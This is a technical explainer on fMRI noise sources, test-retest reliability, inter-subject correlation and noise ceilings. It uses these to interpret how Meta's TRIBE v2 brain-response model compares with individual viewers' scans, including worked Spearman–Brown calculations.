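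Thermal noise probably matters less than that in Meta's comparison. It differs randomly from one voxel to the next, so averaging over n voxels divides it by the square root of n. When Bianciardi and colleagues averaged the signal over the whole visual cortex, about 8,700 voxels, thermal noise shrank by a factor of about 93 and became negligible. The signal for each vertex in Meta's data comes from a ball of tissue with a 3-millimetre radius, which holds about 27 of HCP's 1.6-millimetre voxels, so averaging them could reduce thermal noise about fivefold. The reduction is probably smaller, because aligning the images to a template makes neighbouring voxels share some of their noise.

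### Heartbeat, breathing and head movement

Each heartbeat moves the brain slightly and changes the flow of blood through its vessels. Breathing moves the chest, which disturbs the magnetic field around the head. Breathing also changes the level of carbon dioxide in the blood. Carbon dioxide widens blood vessels, so a few deep breaths can change the BOLD signal even when brain activity stays the same.

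Software can't simply filter out these rhythms, because most scanners take images too slowly to follow them. Suppose a heart beats 63 times a minute and the scanner takes an image every two seconds. The heart completes 2.1 beats between images, so each image catches it a tenth of a beat later in its cycle than the last. In the recording, the heartbeat looks like a slow wave that repeats every 20 seconds. Responses to a film change at similar speeds. *Comparing data-driven physiological denoising approaches for resting-state fMRI* (2024) warns that when a clean-up method removes power from this slow range, researchers cannot tell whether it has removed brain activity or the effects of heartbeat and breathing.

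Averaging neighbouring voxels doesn't solve this problem either. Bianciardi and colleagues found that changes in breathing and heart rate accounted for 9.8% of the variance in single voxels of the visual cortex, but about 23% when they averaged the whole visual cortex. Averaging removed the thermal noise but not these changes, because they affect the entire region at once.

Head movement is harder to express as a percentage because it varies so much between people. Even healthy, cooperative adults move their heads by up to a millimetre during a scan, according to *Are Movement Artifacts in Magnetic Resonance Imaging a Real Problem?* (Havsteen, Ohlhues and colleagues, 2017). The brain's own pulsing moves some regions by up to another 0.1 millimetres. A millimetre matters because the cortex is only a few millimetres thick, and a voxel at its edge can end up in the fluid or white matter next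 to it.

The standard correction for head movement shifts and rotates each image until it lines up with the others. It treats the head as a rigid object that moves only between images. When someone moves while the scanner is still recording an image, different slices show the head in different positions. The movement also changes the magnetic field, which distorts the image in ways that shifting and rotating can't undo.

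### Brain activity unrelated to the film

A viewer who starts to plan dinner during a film has brain activity that the film did not cause. The brain is also active when a person is thinking about nothing in particular. Even a perfect scanner would record this activity, so one person's scan would still match the group average poorly.

Spontaneous activity is a large part of the signal, and averaging within one brain does little to reduce it. When Bianciardi and colleagues averaged the whole visual cortex, it fell only from 2.9% to 2.0%, because neighbouring voxels tend to fluctuate together. Their estimate is what remained after they subtracted the sources they could model, so it may include other noise. Their volunteers were also resting, and people's minds might wander less during a gripping film.

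A stronger magnet does not help much with this noise. *Physiological Noise in Brainstem fMRI* (2013) reports that physiological noise grows with the square of the field strength, while the signal-to-noise ratio grows only linearly. Going from 3 to 7 tesla would therefore multiply physiological noise by about 5.4 and the signal-to-noise ratio by about 2.3. The spontaneous fluctuations in Bianciardi and colleagues' 7-tesla scans were about 1.7 times as large as in an earlier 3-tesla study. A companion paper, *Making the most of fMRI at 7 T* (Bianciardi, van Gelderen and colleagues, 2009), concludes that spontaneous fluctuations limit the gains from stronger magnets and better detectors. This may be why the typical HCP viewer scored only about 0.2 despite the 7-tesla scanner.

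### Attention, interpretation and gaze

Some of the mismatch comes from real differences in how people respond to the film. Listeners can interpret the same story differently, as the two groups given different prompts did. Viewers can also look at different parts of the screen, so a face may be at the centre of one person's vision and at the edge of another's.

If someone stops listening for a minute, the shared response in their language areas weakens and activity from unrelated thoughts takes its place. This lapse is part of their individual response if they would lose interest at the same point every time, but it behaves like noise if they were just tired that day, since it wouldn't happen again.

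Unlike thermal noise and heartbeat, these effects have no typical size, because they depend on the film, the audience and the brain region. An ambiguous ending, for example, leaves much more room for interpretation than a loud noise.

### Functional areas in different places

Two people can respond to a film in the same way and still have a low correlation at a given vertex. Suppose Anna's vertex 1 responds to faces and her vertex 2 to buildings, while Ben's vertex 1 responds to buildings and his vertex 2 to faces. If faces and buildings appear at unrelated moments, their responses will have a correlation near zero at both vertices, even with perfect scans. Swapping Ben's two vertices would raise the correlation to 1.

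Functional alignment methods estimate corrections of this kind. In the best-known method, hyperalignment, the researcher shows both people the same film and puts each person's responses into a table with one row per moment and one column per vertex. Call Anna's table A and Ben's table B. The researcher then finds the rotation R that minimizes the sum of squared differences between BR and A. R can swap vertices, as in the example, or build each of Anna's vertices from a mixture of Ben's. Another method, the shared response model, splits each person's data into time courses common to everyone and a personal map of where in the brain each one appears.

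To measure misplacement, the researcher calculates R from one part of the film and compares the two people on another part. If both steps used the same part, R would fit some of the noise. The rise in ISC after alignment estimates how much of the mismatch came from location. This estimate can be too high, because a rotation that mixes many vertices can also remove differences unrelated to location.

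Khosla, Ngo and colleagues (2020) note in *A shared neural encoding model for the prediction of subject-specific fMRI response* that people's maps are very similar at a coarse scale and differ mainly in fine detail. Misplacement should therefore matter more in Meta's comparison, which uses single vertices, than it would in one that used averages over large regions.

d'Ascoli and colleagues matched people only by anatomy, so their results give no estimate of misplacement. It probably works in the model's favour, though. The group average combines people whose areas sit in slightly different places, which blurs its map. TRIBE v2's shared output layer learned from 25 people with the same kind of variation, so its predictions are likely to have a similar blur. One person's map is sharper than either, and it can score lower for that reason alone.

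### Separating the causes

No single comparison can separate all these causes, but several together can. The following correlations for one vertex are invented for illustration.

| Recordings compared | Correlation | What the two recordings have in common |
|---|---|---|
| One person, two viewings | 0.30 | Shared response and individual response |
| Two people, after functional alignment | 0.20 | Shared response, including responses in slightly different places |
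| Two people, matched by anatomy | 0.15 | Shared response at the same vertex |

When two recordings are equally noisy, the correlation between them equals the share of variance they have in common. In this example, 15% of the variance is response that people share at the same place in the brain. Another 5% comes from misplacement, and 10% from other lasting individual differences. The remaining 70% does not recur when the same person watches the film again, so it counts as noise.

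*Influences of High-Level Features, Gaze, and Scene Transitions* (2016) used part of this design. Its volunteers watched the same film twice, and the researchers correlated the two viewings within each person and between people. They did this separately for people who could look around freely and people who had to keep their eyes on one point, which helps separate differences in gaze from other differences. They also repeated the comparison with a scrambled version of the film.

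Showing someone the same film twice doesn't perfectly separate their response from noise. People react less to a familiar film, so part of a real response can look like noise. A disturbance that happens in both sessions, such as the signal drifting downwards every time the person lies in the scanner, can also be mistaken for a response to the film because it makes the two recordings agree.

Benjamini and Yu (2013), in *The Shuffle Estimator for Explainable Variance in fMRI Experiments*, found a related problem in data from one person who viewed 120 photographs 13 times each. Each of the ten sessions used its own 12 photographs. Measurements from the same session were strongly correlated even when the photographs differed, while measurements from different sessions were not. Slow noise made responses within a session similar, and a simple analysis would have mistaken some of that similarity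 for a response to the photographs.

They rearranged the measurements to mix up which photograph each one belonged to, while keeping the pattern of the noise. Any consistency that remains after this shuffle must come from the noise, so the drop in consistency shows how much the photographs contributed.

Researchers also can't tell from repeated viewings whether noise comes from the scanner, the body or the brain. For that, they need extra measurements, such as Bianciardi and colleagues' recordings of pulse and breathing, or a different way of recording brain activity. *Reliability and signal comparison of OPM-MEG, fMRI & iEEG* (2026) compares repeated film viewings recorded with fMRI, with magnetic sensors near the scalp and with electrodes inside the brains of people with epilepsy. If a response recurred reliably at the electrodes but not in fMRI, the noise would be more likely to come from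 the blood-flow signal or the scanner.

### What repeat-scan studies have found

The best-known figure comes from a 2020 meta-analysis by Elliott and colleagues, which covered 90 experiments with 1,008 people. In most of this research, volunteers do a short task in the scanner, such as matching faces, and repeat it days or months later. Researchers then calculate an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), the share of the variation between people that is stable from one scan to the next.

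The average ICC was 0.397, which is poor on the usual scale. *Test–retest reliability of approach‐avoidance conflict decision‐making during functional magnetic resonance imaging* (2021) gives that scale as poor below 0.4, fair from 0.4 to 0.59, good from 0.6 to 0.74 and excellent above that. *Reliability of the fMRI-based assessment of self-evaluation* (2021) reports that Elliott and colleagues found no significant effect on reliability of the type of task, its design or length, the time between scans, how researchers had chosen the brain regions, or whether the volunteers were patients.

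Other studies have reported somewhat higher values. *The YOUth cohort study* (2020) found average ICCs of 0.44 and 0.52 for two measures from a task that required people to hold back a response, and 0.54 and 0.64 for two measures from an emotion task. The volunteers' behaviour in the first task was much more stable, with an average ICC of 0.85. An earlier meta-analysis of 13 studies found an average of 0.50, with individual values from 0.16 to 0.88.

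An ICC measures whether differences between people are stable, so Elliott and colleagues' figure doesn't mean that 60% of a scan is noise. The shared response that TRIBE v2 predicts adds nothing to an ICC. If everyone's face area responded equally strongly to faces, the ICC would be near zero however clear the response was, because there would be no lasting differences to detect.

Many of these studies also measure the difference between two conditions, which can be much less reliable than either condition alone. In the self-evaluation study, people judged themselves and others in the scanner and returned a year later. Responses to the separate conditions had good reliability in some regions, but the difference between them had poor reliability. Subtraction removes what the two conditions share, including much of the stable signal, and leaves the noise from both.

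Films may give more stable results than rest. *Comparing reliability-based measures of functional connectivity between movie and rest* (2025) cites an ICC of 0.76 for people who watched the same film twice and 0.54 for people who rested. But these figures describe functional connectivity (the tendency of different brain regions to fluctuate together) averaged over the whole brain. A person could have stable connectivity without responding to each scene the same way both times.

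Evidence about time courses is closer to Meta's comparison. In *When most fMRI connectivity cannot be detected* (2024), volunteers did the same sequence of task items twice. The group's average fMRI signal was almost identical both times. The group's average response time for each item also repeated well (a correlation of 0.83), but individual people's response times did not. Response times don't depend on the quality of a scan, so this inconsistency came from the people themselves.

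### Evidence that part of the mismatch is individual signal

Three studies have found that training a model on one person's scans helps it predict that person's later responses better than general training does. This suggests that not everything outside the shared response is noise.

Khosla and colleagues tested this in ten of the HCP viewers. Their model had a main network shared by everyone and separate final layers for each person. They trained it on three films of about 15 minutes each and tested it on a fourth. Each person's own layers predicted that person's scan better than other people's layers did on average. The model also predicted where each person's brain would respond to pictures of faces and places in a separate experiment. Each predicted map resembled that person's real map more than anyone else's. Ten people is a small sample, but they come from the dataset in which TRIBE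 v2 had its largest lead over the median viewer.

d'Ascoli and colleagues ran a similar test on a much larger scale. They fine-tuned TRIBE v2 on half of each test participant's data, at most an hour, in a single pass. Its predictions of individual scans improved significantly in all the datasets, and were two to four times as accurate as those of a linear model trained from scratch on each person.

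Some of the improvement may come from the model adapting to the new study's scanner, processing or type of film rather than to the individual viewer, because d'Ascoli and colleagues let every weight in the model change, including those in the main network. One could check by fine-tuning the model on one viewer and testing it on another from the same study. Any extra gain for the original viewer would be individual signal.

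Moussa and Toneva's speech model, RABBiT, gives more specific evidence because they kept its main network fixed. For each new listener, they adjusted only about 115,000 weights that control the model's departures from the typical response. Nineteen people had listened to a 56-minute story. Moussa and Toneva adjusted the model on 5 to 40 minutes of each person's scan and tested it on the last ten minutes.

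| Minutes of the person's own data | Average gain over the general prediction | Gain or loss of a standard model trained only on that person |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | +21% | −30% |
| 10 | +31% | −9% |
| 20 | +48% | +6% |
| 30 | +52% | +19% |
| 40 | +56% | +26% |

The last column shows how noisy a single person's data are. A standard model trained only on five or ten minutes of one listener's scans did worse than a prediction that used no data from that listener.

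The percentages overstate the effect because they are averages across brain regions, and a tiny improvement in a region with a very low starting score can be a large percentage gain. For the language regions taken together, the first five minutes of data raised the correlation by only about 0.01, from a starting value of 0.139.

After ten minutes of data, the largest gains were in higher language regions (30–90%), not in the areas that process sound. Moussa and Toneva conclude that individual differences in these regions are structured and not just noise. Their result supports this but doesn't show what the differences are. The adjusted weights could reflect how a person understands stories or where their language areas lie.

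Moussa and Toneva had expected this pattern because they had earlier compared listeners' scores with and without their own scan in the group average. They took the large drops in frontal and parietal language regions as a sign of individual structure.

Noise alone can also cause a large drop. Suppose 20 people listen to a story and have no individual responses, so each scan contains only the shared response and unrelated noise.

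| Shared response, as a share of each scan's variance | Correlation with the listener included | Correlation with the listener left out | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.66 | 0.61 | 7% |
| 2% | 0.26 | 0.07 | 72% |

When the shared response is weak, most of the first correlation comes from the listener's own noise. This effect would have been strong in the diagnostic, because its three stories had only 18 to 23 listeners each. Moussa and Toneva also note that auditory regions have a much better signal-to-noise ratio than some higher regions. The diagnostic therefore shows that auditory responses are widely shared and frontal ones much less so, but it can't separate individual response from noise in the rest of the frontal signal. The gains from personal data are better evidence that some of it is individual.

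### Why Meta's comparison can't isolate scanner noise

Group-predictivity depends on how much of a person's scan is shared response, and noise and individual response lower it in the same way. At a vertex where a viewer's scan correlates at 0.2 with the average of a large group, about 4% of the scan's variance is shared. The other 96% could be almost all noise, or half noise and half individual response, and the correlation would still be 0.2.

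If most of the 96% were thermal noise, a better scanner would bring the person's scan much closer to the group average. If most of it were spontaneous activity, a better scanner would mainly record that activity more accurately. If much of it were individual response, the scan would contain information about the person that both the group average and TRIBE v2's general prediction lack.

HCP viewers saw one short clip more than once, and Khosla and colleagues used these repeats to estimate how noisy each person's recording was. The same repeats could show how much of a typical viewer's mismatch with the group is stable, at least for that clip.

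Some disturbances do not lower the match. In teaching slides for the US National Institute of Mental Health, Handwerker (2024) describes people whose depth of breathing changed in step with a task of telling letters from numbers, and he points out that no amount of averaging removes structured noise. Similarly, if a film changes most viewers' breathing at the same moment, the resulting change in blood flow stays in the group average. Because it is part of the shared response, it can raise both the viewers' scores and TRIBE v2's.

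## How many people's scans is one prediction worth?

In the HCP data, one TRIBE v2 prediction matches the shared response about as well as the average of four or five viewers' scans would. This estimate comes from the two HCP scores and a formula for how averaging scans reduces noise. The same formula explains how the model can outscore most people with a correlation of only 0.4, and why everyone's score depends on the size of the group.

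### What averaging does

Suppose one person's time course at a vertex has a variance of 1. The shared response makes up a fraction ρ of that variance, and individual response and noise make up the other 1 − ρ. If the individual responses and noise are unrelated from person to person, ρ is also the correlation between any two people's scans at that vertex.

Now average the scans of n people. The shared response is the same in every scan, so its variance stays at ρ, while the variance of everything else shrinks to (1 − ρ)/n. The reliability of the average is the share of its variance that comes from the shared response:

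reliability of n scans = ρ / (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n) = nρ / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

This is the Spearman–Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published independently in 1910. Psychologists use it to work out how much more reliable a test becomes when they add questions. Here, we add people instead of questions. If a single scan's reliability, ρ, is 0.045, the average of five scans has a reliability of 0.19, the average of 20 scans 0.48 and the average of 176 scans 0.89.

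The correlation between an average and the true shared response is the square root of the average's reliability. For a single scan, that is √ρ. But researchers never have the true shared response, only an average that still contains some noise. One person's scan therefore correlates with the average of n other people at

group-predictivity = √ρ × √(reliability of n scans)

The first factor reflects the noise and individual response in the person's own scan, and the second reflects how much of both remains in the average.

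### When the model beats a single scan

Let c be the correlation between the model's prediction and the true shared response. The model faces the same noisy average as the person does, so for a group of N people

R_group = c × √(reliability of N scans)

The second factor is almost the same in both formulas, differing only because the model's target includes all N people, while each person's target leaves that person out. In a group of 176, this changes the result by less than a tenth of a percent, so the factor effectively cancels and the model beats a typical person whenever c is greater than √ρ.

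When people's responses agree weakly, the model can beat the typical scan even if its correlation with the shared response is very low. If ρ is 0.04, it needs a correlation above 0.2, which means accounting for more than 4% of the shared response's variance.

Some people's scans also contain more of the shared response than others. A scan predicts the typical response better than the model does if the shared response makes up more than c² of the scan's variance. The scan of someone who lies still and follows the film closely may exceed this threshold even when the median viewer's does not. People vary a lot in this respect. In the Narratives recordings, Nastase and colleagues found a mean leave-one-out ISC of 0.55 in the left early auditory cortex, with a standard deviation of 0.17. This variation is one reason to expect a model to beat most people's scans but not all of them.

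### The HCP estimate

d'Ascoli and colleagues do not report ρ, c or an equivalent number of people. All three can be estimated from their two HCP scores, a median group-predictivity of about 0.2 and an R_group of about 0.4, if the whole brain is treated as having a single ρ.

1. The median viewer's scan correlates at 0.2 with the average of 175 others. Solving √ρ × √(reliability of 175 scans) = 0.2 gives ρ ≈ 0.045.
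2. With that ρ, the average of all 176 viewers has a reliability of 0.89, and the square root of 0.89 is 0.94. The model's correlation with the true shared response is therefore c ≈ 0.4/0.94 ≈ 0.42.
3. The average of k scans is as good as the prediction when its reliability equals c². Solving the Spearman–Brown formula for k gives

k = c²(1 − ρ) / (ρ(1 − c²)) ≈ 4.7

The average of four viewers' scans would correlate with the shared response at 0.40, and the average of five at 0.44. The model's prediction falls between them at 0.42. The average of ten would reach 0.57.

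The two scores are rounded, and the result is fairly sensitive to them. With R_group at 0.4, a median of 0.18 would make the prediction worth 5.8 people's scans, and a median of 0.22 would make it worth 3.8.

Under these assumptions, a model that scores twice as high as a single scan is always worth at least four people's scans. When ρ is very small, almost all of an average's variance is noise. Averaging four scans halves the size of the noise, which roughly doubles the correlation with the shared response. As ρ rises, each extra scan helps less because the correlation can't go above 1, so doubling one person's score takes more than four people.

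The estimate also assumes that one viewer's departures from the shared response are unrelated to another's, which isn't strictly true in HCP. *Stimulus Selection Influences Prediction of Individual Phenotypes in Naturalistic Conditions* reports that the 178 people with complete film recordings came from 90 families. Relatives may respond more alike than strangers, which would raise a viewer's score when a brother or sister is in the average. But even if siblings' scans correlated at 0.145 instead of 0.045, the typical viewer's score would rise by about 1%, because one relative is only one of the 175 people in the average.

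Larger subgroups are a more serious problem. The Narratives story "Sherlock" is a recording of someone recalling a television episode, and half of its 36 listeners had watched the episode beforehand. If the two groups respond differently, the average of all 36 may not describe either group well, and no single ρ applies to every pair of listeners.

### Why group size changes the scores

The table shows what the formulas predict for groups of different sizes if ρ is 0.045 and c is 0.42 in all of them.

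| People in the group | Example | Typical person, left out of the average | Typical person, included in the average | Model (R_group) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Most NNDb films | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| 18 | A small Narratives group | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| 82 | "Pie Man" | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| 176 | HCP | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.40 |

The model's score doubles from the first row to the last, although the model is equally good in both. The score of a person left out of the average also roughly doubles. The model's score stays about twice the typical person's throughout, but the gap between them widens from 0.11 to 0.20.

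More than half of the 86 viewers in NNDb were in groups of six. Aliko, Huang and colleagues (2020) report in *A naturalistic neuroimaging database for understanding the brain using ecological stimuli* that 20 people watched *500 Days of Summer*, 18 watched *Citizenfour*, and six watched each of the other eight films. They considered six the minimum for comparing viewers of the same film, and chose to use many films so that findings would be less likely to depend on any one of them.

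A longer recording doesn't make up for a small group. It contains more moments, which makes the correlation more precise, but the group's average at each moment is just as noisy. *The Shawshank Redemption* runs for more than two hours and "Pie Man" for seven and a half minutes, yet with ρ at 0.045, the average of six *Shawshank* viewers would have a reliability of 0.22, against 0.79 for the 82 "Pie Man" listeners.

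Group size also matters when researchers estimate ρ. In their tutorial on inter-subject correlation, Nastase and colleagues give the shortcut of squaring a person's leave-one-out correlation. In HCP this gives 0.04, close to the 0.045 from the full formula. In a group of six it would give less than 0.01, about a fifth of the true value, because the shortcut treats the average of the other five people as noise-free.

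Moussa and Toneva offer a different account of how a model can exceed the leave-one-out score. They write that this can happen in a small group because the group average is noisy, while the model's prediction is the same for everyone. But noise in the average lowers the model's score too. Most of the model's lead comes from the noise and individual response in the single scan it is compared with, so the lead persists in a group of 176. A small group gives the model a slight extra advantage, because the average it is scored against includes one more person than the average each viewer is scored against. With ρ at 0.045, this lowers the score the model has to exceed by about 7% in a group of six and by less than 2% in a group of 18.

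### Why a person must be left out of the average

Each scan makes up 1/N of the average of N people. If that average includes the person being scored, their correlation with it rises to

√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)

The second term under the square root comes entirely from the match between the person's scan and itself. In a group of six with ρ at 0.045, the shared response adds 0.045 under the square root and the self-match adds 0.159. The score is therefore 0.45, compared with 0.09 when the person is left out of the average.

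This is enough to reverse the result. In a group of six, the model would score 0.20, more than twice as high as a typical viewer who is left out of the average but less than half as high as one who is included. Even a perfect prediction of the shared response would reach only 0.47, barely above the included viewer's 0.45. With these values of ρ and c, the model would need a group of at least 22 to beat a typical included viewer, which is more viewers than any of the NNDb films had.

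Yet the model did predict the average response better than most NNDb viewers' scans did. If those viewers' responses agree with one another about as weakly as HCP viewers' do, d'Ascoli and colleagues must have compared each viewer's scan with an average that excluded that viewer.

The same problem arises in other work with noisy scans. Papathanasiou, Achterberg and colleagues (2026), in *Task-guided cross-subject latent alignment*, compress a person's fMRI response to a picture and then reconstruct it. A reconstruction can score well by reproducing the noise in the original scan, such as the effects of breathing. So they also compare the reconstruction with a separate scan, with different noise, of the same person looking at the same picture.

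### What happens where people agree more

If the model's correlation with the shared response stayed at 0.42, its advantage would disappear quickly as people's agreement increased.

| Correlation between two people (ρ) | Single scan's correlation with the shared response (√ρ) | Number of people one prediction is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.14 | 10.7 |
| 0.045 | 0.21 | 4.7 |
| 0.10 | 0.32 | 2.0 |
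| 0.18 | 0.42 | 1.0 |
| 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.5 |

At a ρ of 0.18, the prediction is worth exactly one scan, and above that a typical person's scan is the better predictor. The last row is realistic for some regions. Nastase and colleagues found a leave-one-out ISC of 0.55 in the left early auditory cortex, which implies a ρ of about 0.3, although averaging the signal over the whole region helped to raise it. A better scanner would also raise a dataset's ρ.

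In practice, c varies. Regions where people agree strongly often follow simple features of the stimulus, such as the loudness of speech, and these regions are also easier for a model to predict. In Moussa and Toneva's results for their model, RABBiT, c and the agreement between people change together. The first two columns of numbers below are their scores for several Narratives stories. The other three are calculated from the formulas, assuming 24 listeners per story.

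| Region | Person left out | RABBiT's R_group | ρ | c | Number of people one prediction is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary auditory cortex | 0.27 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.64 | 6.3 |
| Broca's area | 0.100 | 0.188 | 0.026 | 0.30 | 3.7 |
| Frontal pole (the very front of the brain) | 0.039 | 0.074 | 0.009 | 0.18 | 3.7 |

The frontal pole figure comes from a version of RABBiT that covers the whole cortex. Agreement between listeners is more than ten times as high in the auditory cortex as in the frontal pole, yet a prediction is worth about four to six people's scans in all three regions. The assumed group size has little effect on these estimates. For the auditory cortex, the estimate stays between 5.8 and 6.5 for any group size from 18 to 82.

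These regional figures suggest that four or five people is a sensible order of magnitude for HCP, but they come from a different model and from stories instead of films. The HCP estimate itself rests on one ρ for the whole brain, whereas d'Ascoli and colleagues average correlations from many separate regions. Very different patterns can produce the same two averages:

- Suppose that half of the cortex responds to the film and the other half doesn't. The median viewer scores 0.4 in the responsive half and zero elsewhere, and the model scores 0.8 and zero. In the responsive half, one prediction is worth about ten people.
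- Suppose instead that the model scores 0.4 everywhere, while the median viewer scores 0.35 in one half and 0.05 in the other. One prediction is then worth 1.4 people in the first half and about 95 in the second.

In both cases the averages are still 0.2 and 0.4, so the published scores can't show which pattern is closer to the truth.

Researchers could measure how many people's scans one prediction is worth without assuming a value of ρ. They could average the scans of a few randomly chosen HCP viewers, correlate that average with the average of everyone else, and score TRIBE v2 against the same target. They could then add viewers until the small group's average scored higher than the model, and repeat this for each region. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* describes a related method, which predicts one person's scan from pools of other people's scans and tracks how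 the score changes as the pool grows. If a single ρ of 0.045 describes HCP well, the small group's average should first score higher than TRIBE v2 when the group has five viewers.

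## How close does the prediction come to the noise ceiling?

TRIBE v2 probably falls well short of its noise ceiling, the highest score a perfect model could reach against noisy data. In HCP, a perfect prediction of the shared response would correlate at about 0.94 with the average of 176 viewers, while TRIBE v2 reached about 0.4. The 0.94 is a rough calculation, because d'Ascoli and colleagues give no ceiling for R_group. A model can therefore predict the average response better than most people's scans do and still miss most of the response those people share.

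### What a noise ceiling is for

A low correlation can come from a poor model or from noisy data. *Measuring the Performance of Neural Models* (Schoppe, Harper and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a score of 0.5, which could come from an excellent model tested on noisy recordings or a rather poor model tested on clean ones.

The scores of the first TRIBE model, from 2025, are hard to interpret for this reason. Its predictions correlated at 0.32 with scans of four people watching new episodes of *Friends*, but at only 0.17 when the same people watched a silent Charlie Chaplin film. d'Ascoli and colleagues had trained the model mostly on *Friends*, so it may have been worse at predicting responses to Chaplin. But the Chaplin scans may also have been noisier, in which case no model could have scored highly.

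To separate these explanations, researchers estimate what a perfect model would score on the same recordings, then divide the real model's score by that ceiling to get the normalized correlation. If the ceilings were 0.6 for *Friends* and 0.3 for Chaplin, the normalized correlations would be 0.53 and 0.57, and the model would have done about equally well on both.

Lage-Castellanos, Valente and colleagues (2019), in *Methods for computing the maximum performance of computational models of fMRI responses*, define the perfect model as the one that truly underlies the responses, fitted with unlimited training data. Only the noise in the test recordings then limits its score:

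ceiling = √(explainable variance / total variance)

Explainable variance is the part of the signal's variance that a model could in principle predict. If it makes up 25% of the total, a perfect model's predictions have a correlation of 0.5 with the signal. Real models learn from limited data, so even a well-designed model can fall short of this ceiling.

### Ceilings from repeat viewings

When one person watches the same clip several times, the response to the clip recurs and the noise mostly doesn't. Suppose the person watches it ten times, and the signal at one vertex has a variance of 1 in each viewing. Averaging the viewings preserves the response but cuts the variance of the noise to a tenth. The average would therefore have a variance of 0.1 if the signal were all noise, and 1 if it contained no noise.

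Schoppe and colleagues use this to calculate the explainable variance, S, from n viewings:

S = (n × variance of the average − mean variance of a single viewing) / (n − 1)

If the average of the ten viewings has a variance of 0.28, S is (10 × 0.28 − 1)/9 = 0.2. The noise in a single viewing, E, makes up the other 0.8. The ceiling then depends on how many viewings go into the recording that the model has to predict:

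ceiling for the average of n viewings = √(S / (S + E/n))

The ceiling is √0.2 = 0.45 for a single viewing and √(0.2/0.28) = 0.85 for the average of all ten. A model that scored 0.4 would be close to the ceiling for a single viewing but below half the ceiling for the average.

Many researchers use a split-half method instead. They divide the viewings into two halves, average each half and correlate the two averages. Each half contains only half of the data, so they then correct for this:

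ceiling for the average of all viewings = √(2 × r_half / (1 + r_half))

Here r_half is the correlation between the halves, and the fraction under the root is the Spearman–Brown formula for twice as much data. In the example, r_half would be 0.56, which again gives a ceiling of 0.85. But the answer varies slightly with how the viewings are divided, and Schoppe and colleagues note that a set of 20 can be halved in 92,378 ways.

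Both methods can go wrong if the noise isn't independent from one viewing to the next. Lage-Castellanos and colleagues found that estimates based on the noise within a single scanning run make the ceiling too high, because a person's responses also vary from run to run.

### Ceilings from agreement between people

Few volunteers will watch a feature film ten times, so researchers with group data often use other people's scans in place of repeated scans of the same person. *Sequence learning recodes cortical representations instead of strengthening initial ones* describes a common method that brackets the noise ceiling between two estimates. The upper estimate is each person's correlation with the full group average, which is too high because the average includes that person's own data. The lower estimate is the leave-one-out correlation, which compares each person with the average of the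 others and is too low because that average still contains noise.

The two estimates are close together when the group is large. With the ρ of 0.045 estimated for HCP, they are 0.20 and 0.22 for 176 people. The true ceiling for predicting one viewer's scan, √0.045 = 0.21, lies between them. For six people the estimates are 0.09 and 0.45, too far apart to be useful.

Noise ceilings based on repeat viewings and on agreement between people also apply to different kinds of model. The repeat-viewing ceiling counts responses particular to one person as explainable, because a model trained on that person could learn to predict them. TRIBE v2's general prediction is the same for everyone, so these responses count as noise for it.

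| What the model has to predict | Ceiling | Are individual responses explainable? |
|---|---|---|
| One scan of a person the model knows | √r, where r is the correlation between two viewings | Yes |
| The average of n viewings by that person | √(S / (S + E/n)) | Yes |
| One scan, with the same prediction for everyone | √ρ | No |
| The average of N people | √(Nρ / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)) | No |

### Why a model can exceed an estimated ceiling

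On average, no model that receives only the stimulus can beat the true ceiling. But researchers can only estimate that ceiling, and a model may score above the estimate if it is too low. Noise in a short recording can also raise a good model's score if it happens to rise and fall with the true response. Lage-Castellanos and colleagues simulated the same experiment 100 times at each level of noise. Their estimates of the ceiling scattered around the true value, most widely where the ceiling was low.

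If the true correlation between two halves of the data is 0.2 and the recording contains 100 independent moments, chance will typically shift the measured correlation by about 0.1 in either direction, or about half its true value.

| Measured correlation between halves | Estimated ceiling | Normalized correlation of a model that scores 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.43 | 1.17 |
| 0.2 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
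| 0.3 | 0.68 | 0.74 |

In the first row, the model seems to score higher than a perfect prediction would. A hundred independent moments is a plausible number because the BOLD signal changes slowly. In one of their significance tests, d'Ascoli and colleagues kept only one time point per minute to ensure independent samples. At that rate, HCP's hour of film would supply just 60.

Averaging over thousands of vertices evens out much of this error. But dividing by a ceiling near zero can still produce implausibly high values, which can distort the mean.

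A model can also exceed the ceiling consistently if it has access to the noise in the test recording. Papathanasiou and colleagues, whose model compresses and reconstructs scans, treat normalized scores above 100% as a sign that the reconstruction includes activity the picture did not cause. TRIBE v2 never receives the scans it has to predict, so it can't raise its score by copying their noise.

### Beating "the human ceiling"

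A model can score above the level of agreement between people, even though Moussa and Toneva label that level the "inter-subject ceiling" in a chart of TRIBE v2's scores on Narratives stories. In the primary auditory cortex, their own model, RABBiT, reached an R_group of about 0.55, roughly twice the listeners' leave-one-out correlation of about 0.27.

Moussa and Toneva resolve the paradox by calling the leave-one-out correlation the natural ceiling for predicting an individual listener, but "not a strict ceiling" for predicting the group average. The average contains much less noise than one listener's scan, so a perfect model can match the average far more closely.

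With the ρ of about 0.10 estimated earlier for this region, the correct ceiling for an average of 24 listeners is about 0.85. RABBiT's 0.55 is 64% of the ceiling, not 204%. The model therefore captured about 41% (0.64²) of the variance in the shared response.

Noise in the averages of small groups, the paper's other explanation, accounts for little of the model's lead over the typical listener, because it lowers both scores in nearly the same proportion. With the values estimated for the auditory cortex, the model would score 0.52 and the typical listener 0.26 in the smallest group, of 18 people, compared with 0.61 and 0.30 in the largest, of 82.

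Moussa and Toneva also say that a model can exceed the leave-one-out correlation when a region's responses are very similar across people. But greater similarity makes each listener's scan a better predictor of the group, which is harder for a model to beat unless its accuracy rises too. In their results, the model's lead is at least as large where people agree less. In the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, for example, listeners' leave-one-out correlation was only 0.033, while a version of RABBiT that covers the whole cortex scored 0.077, more than twice as high.

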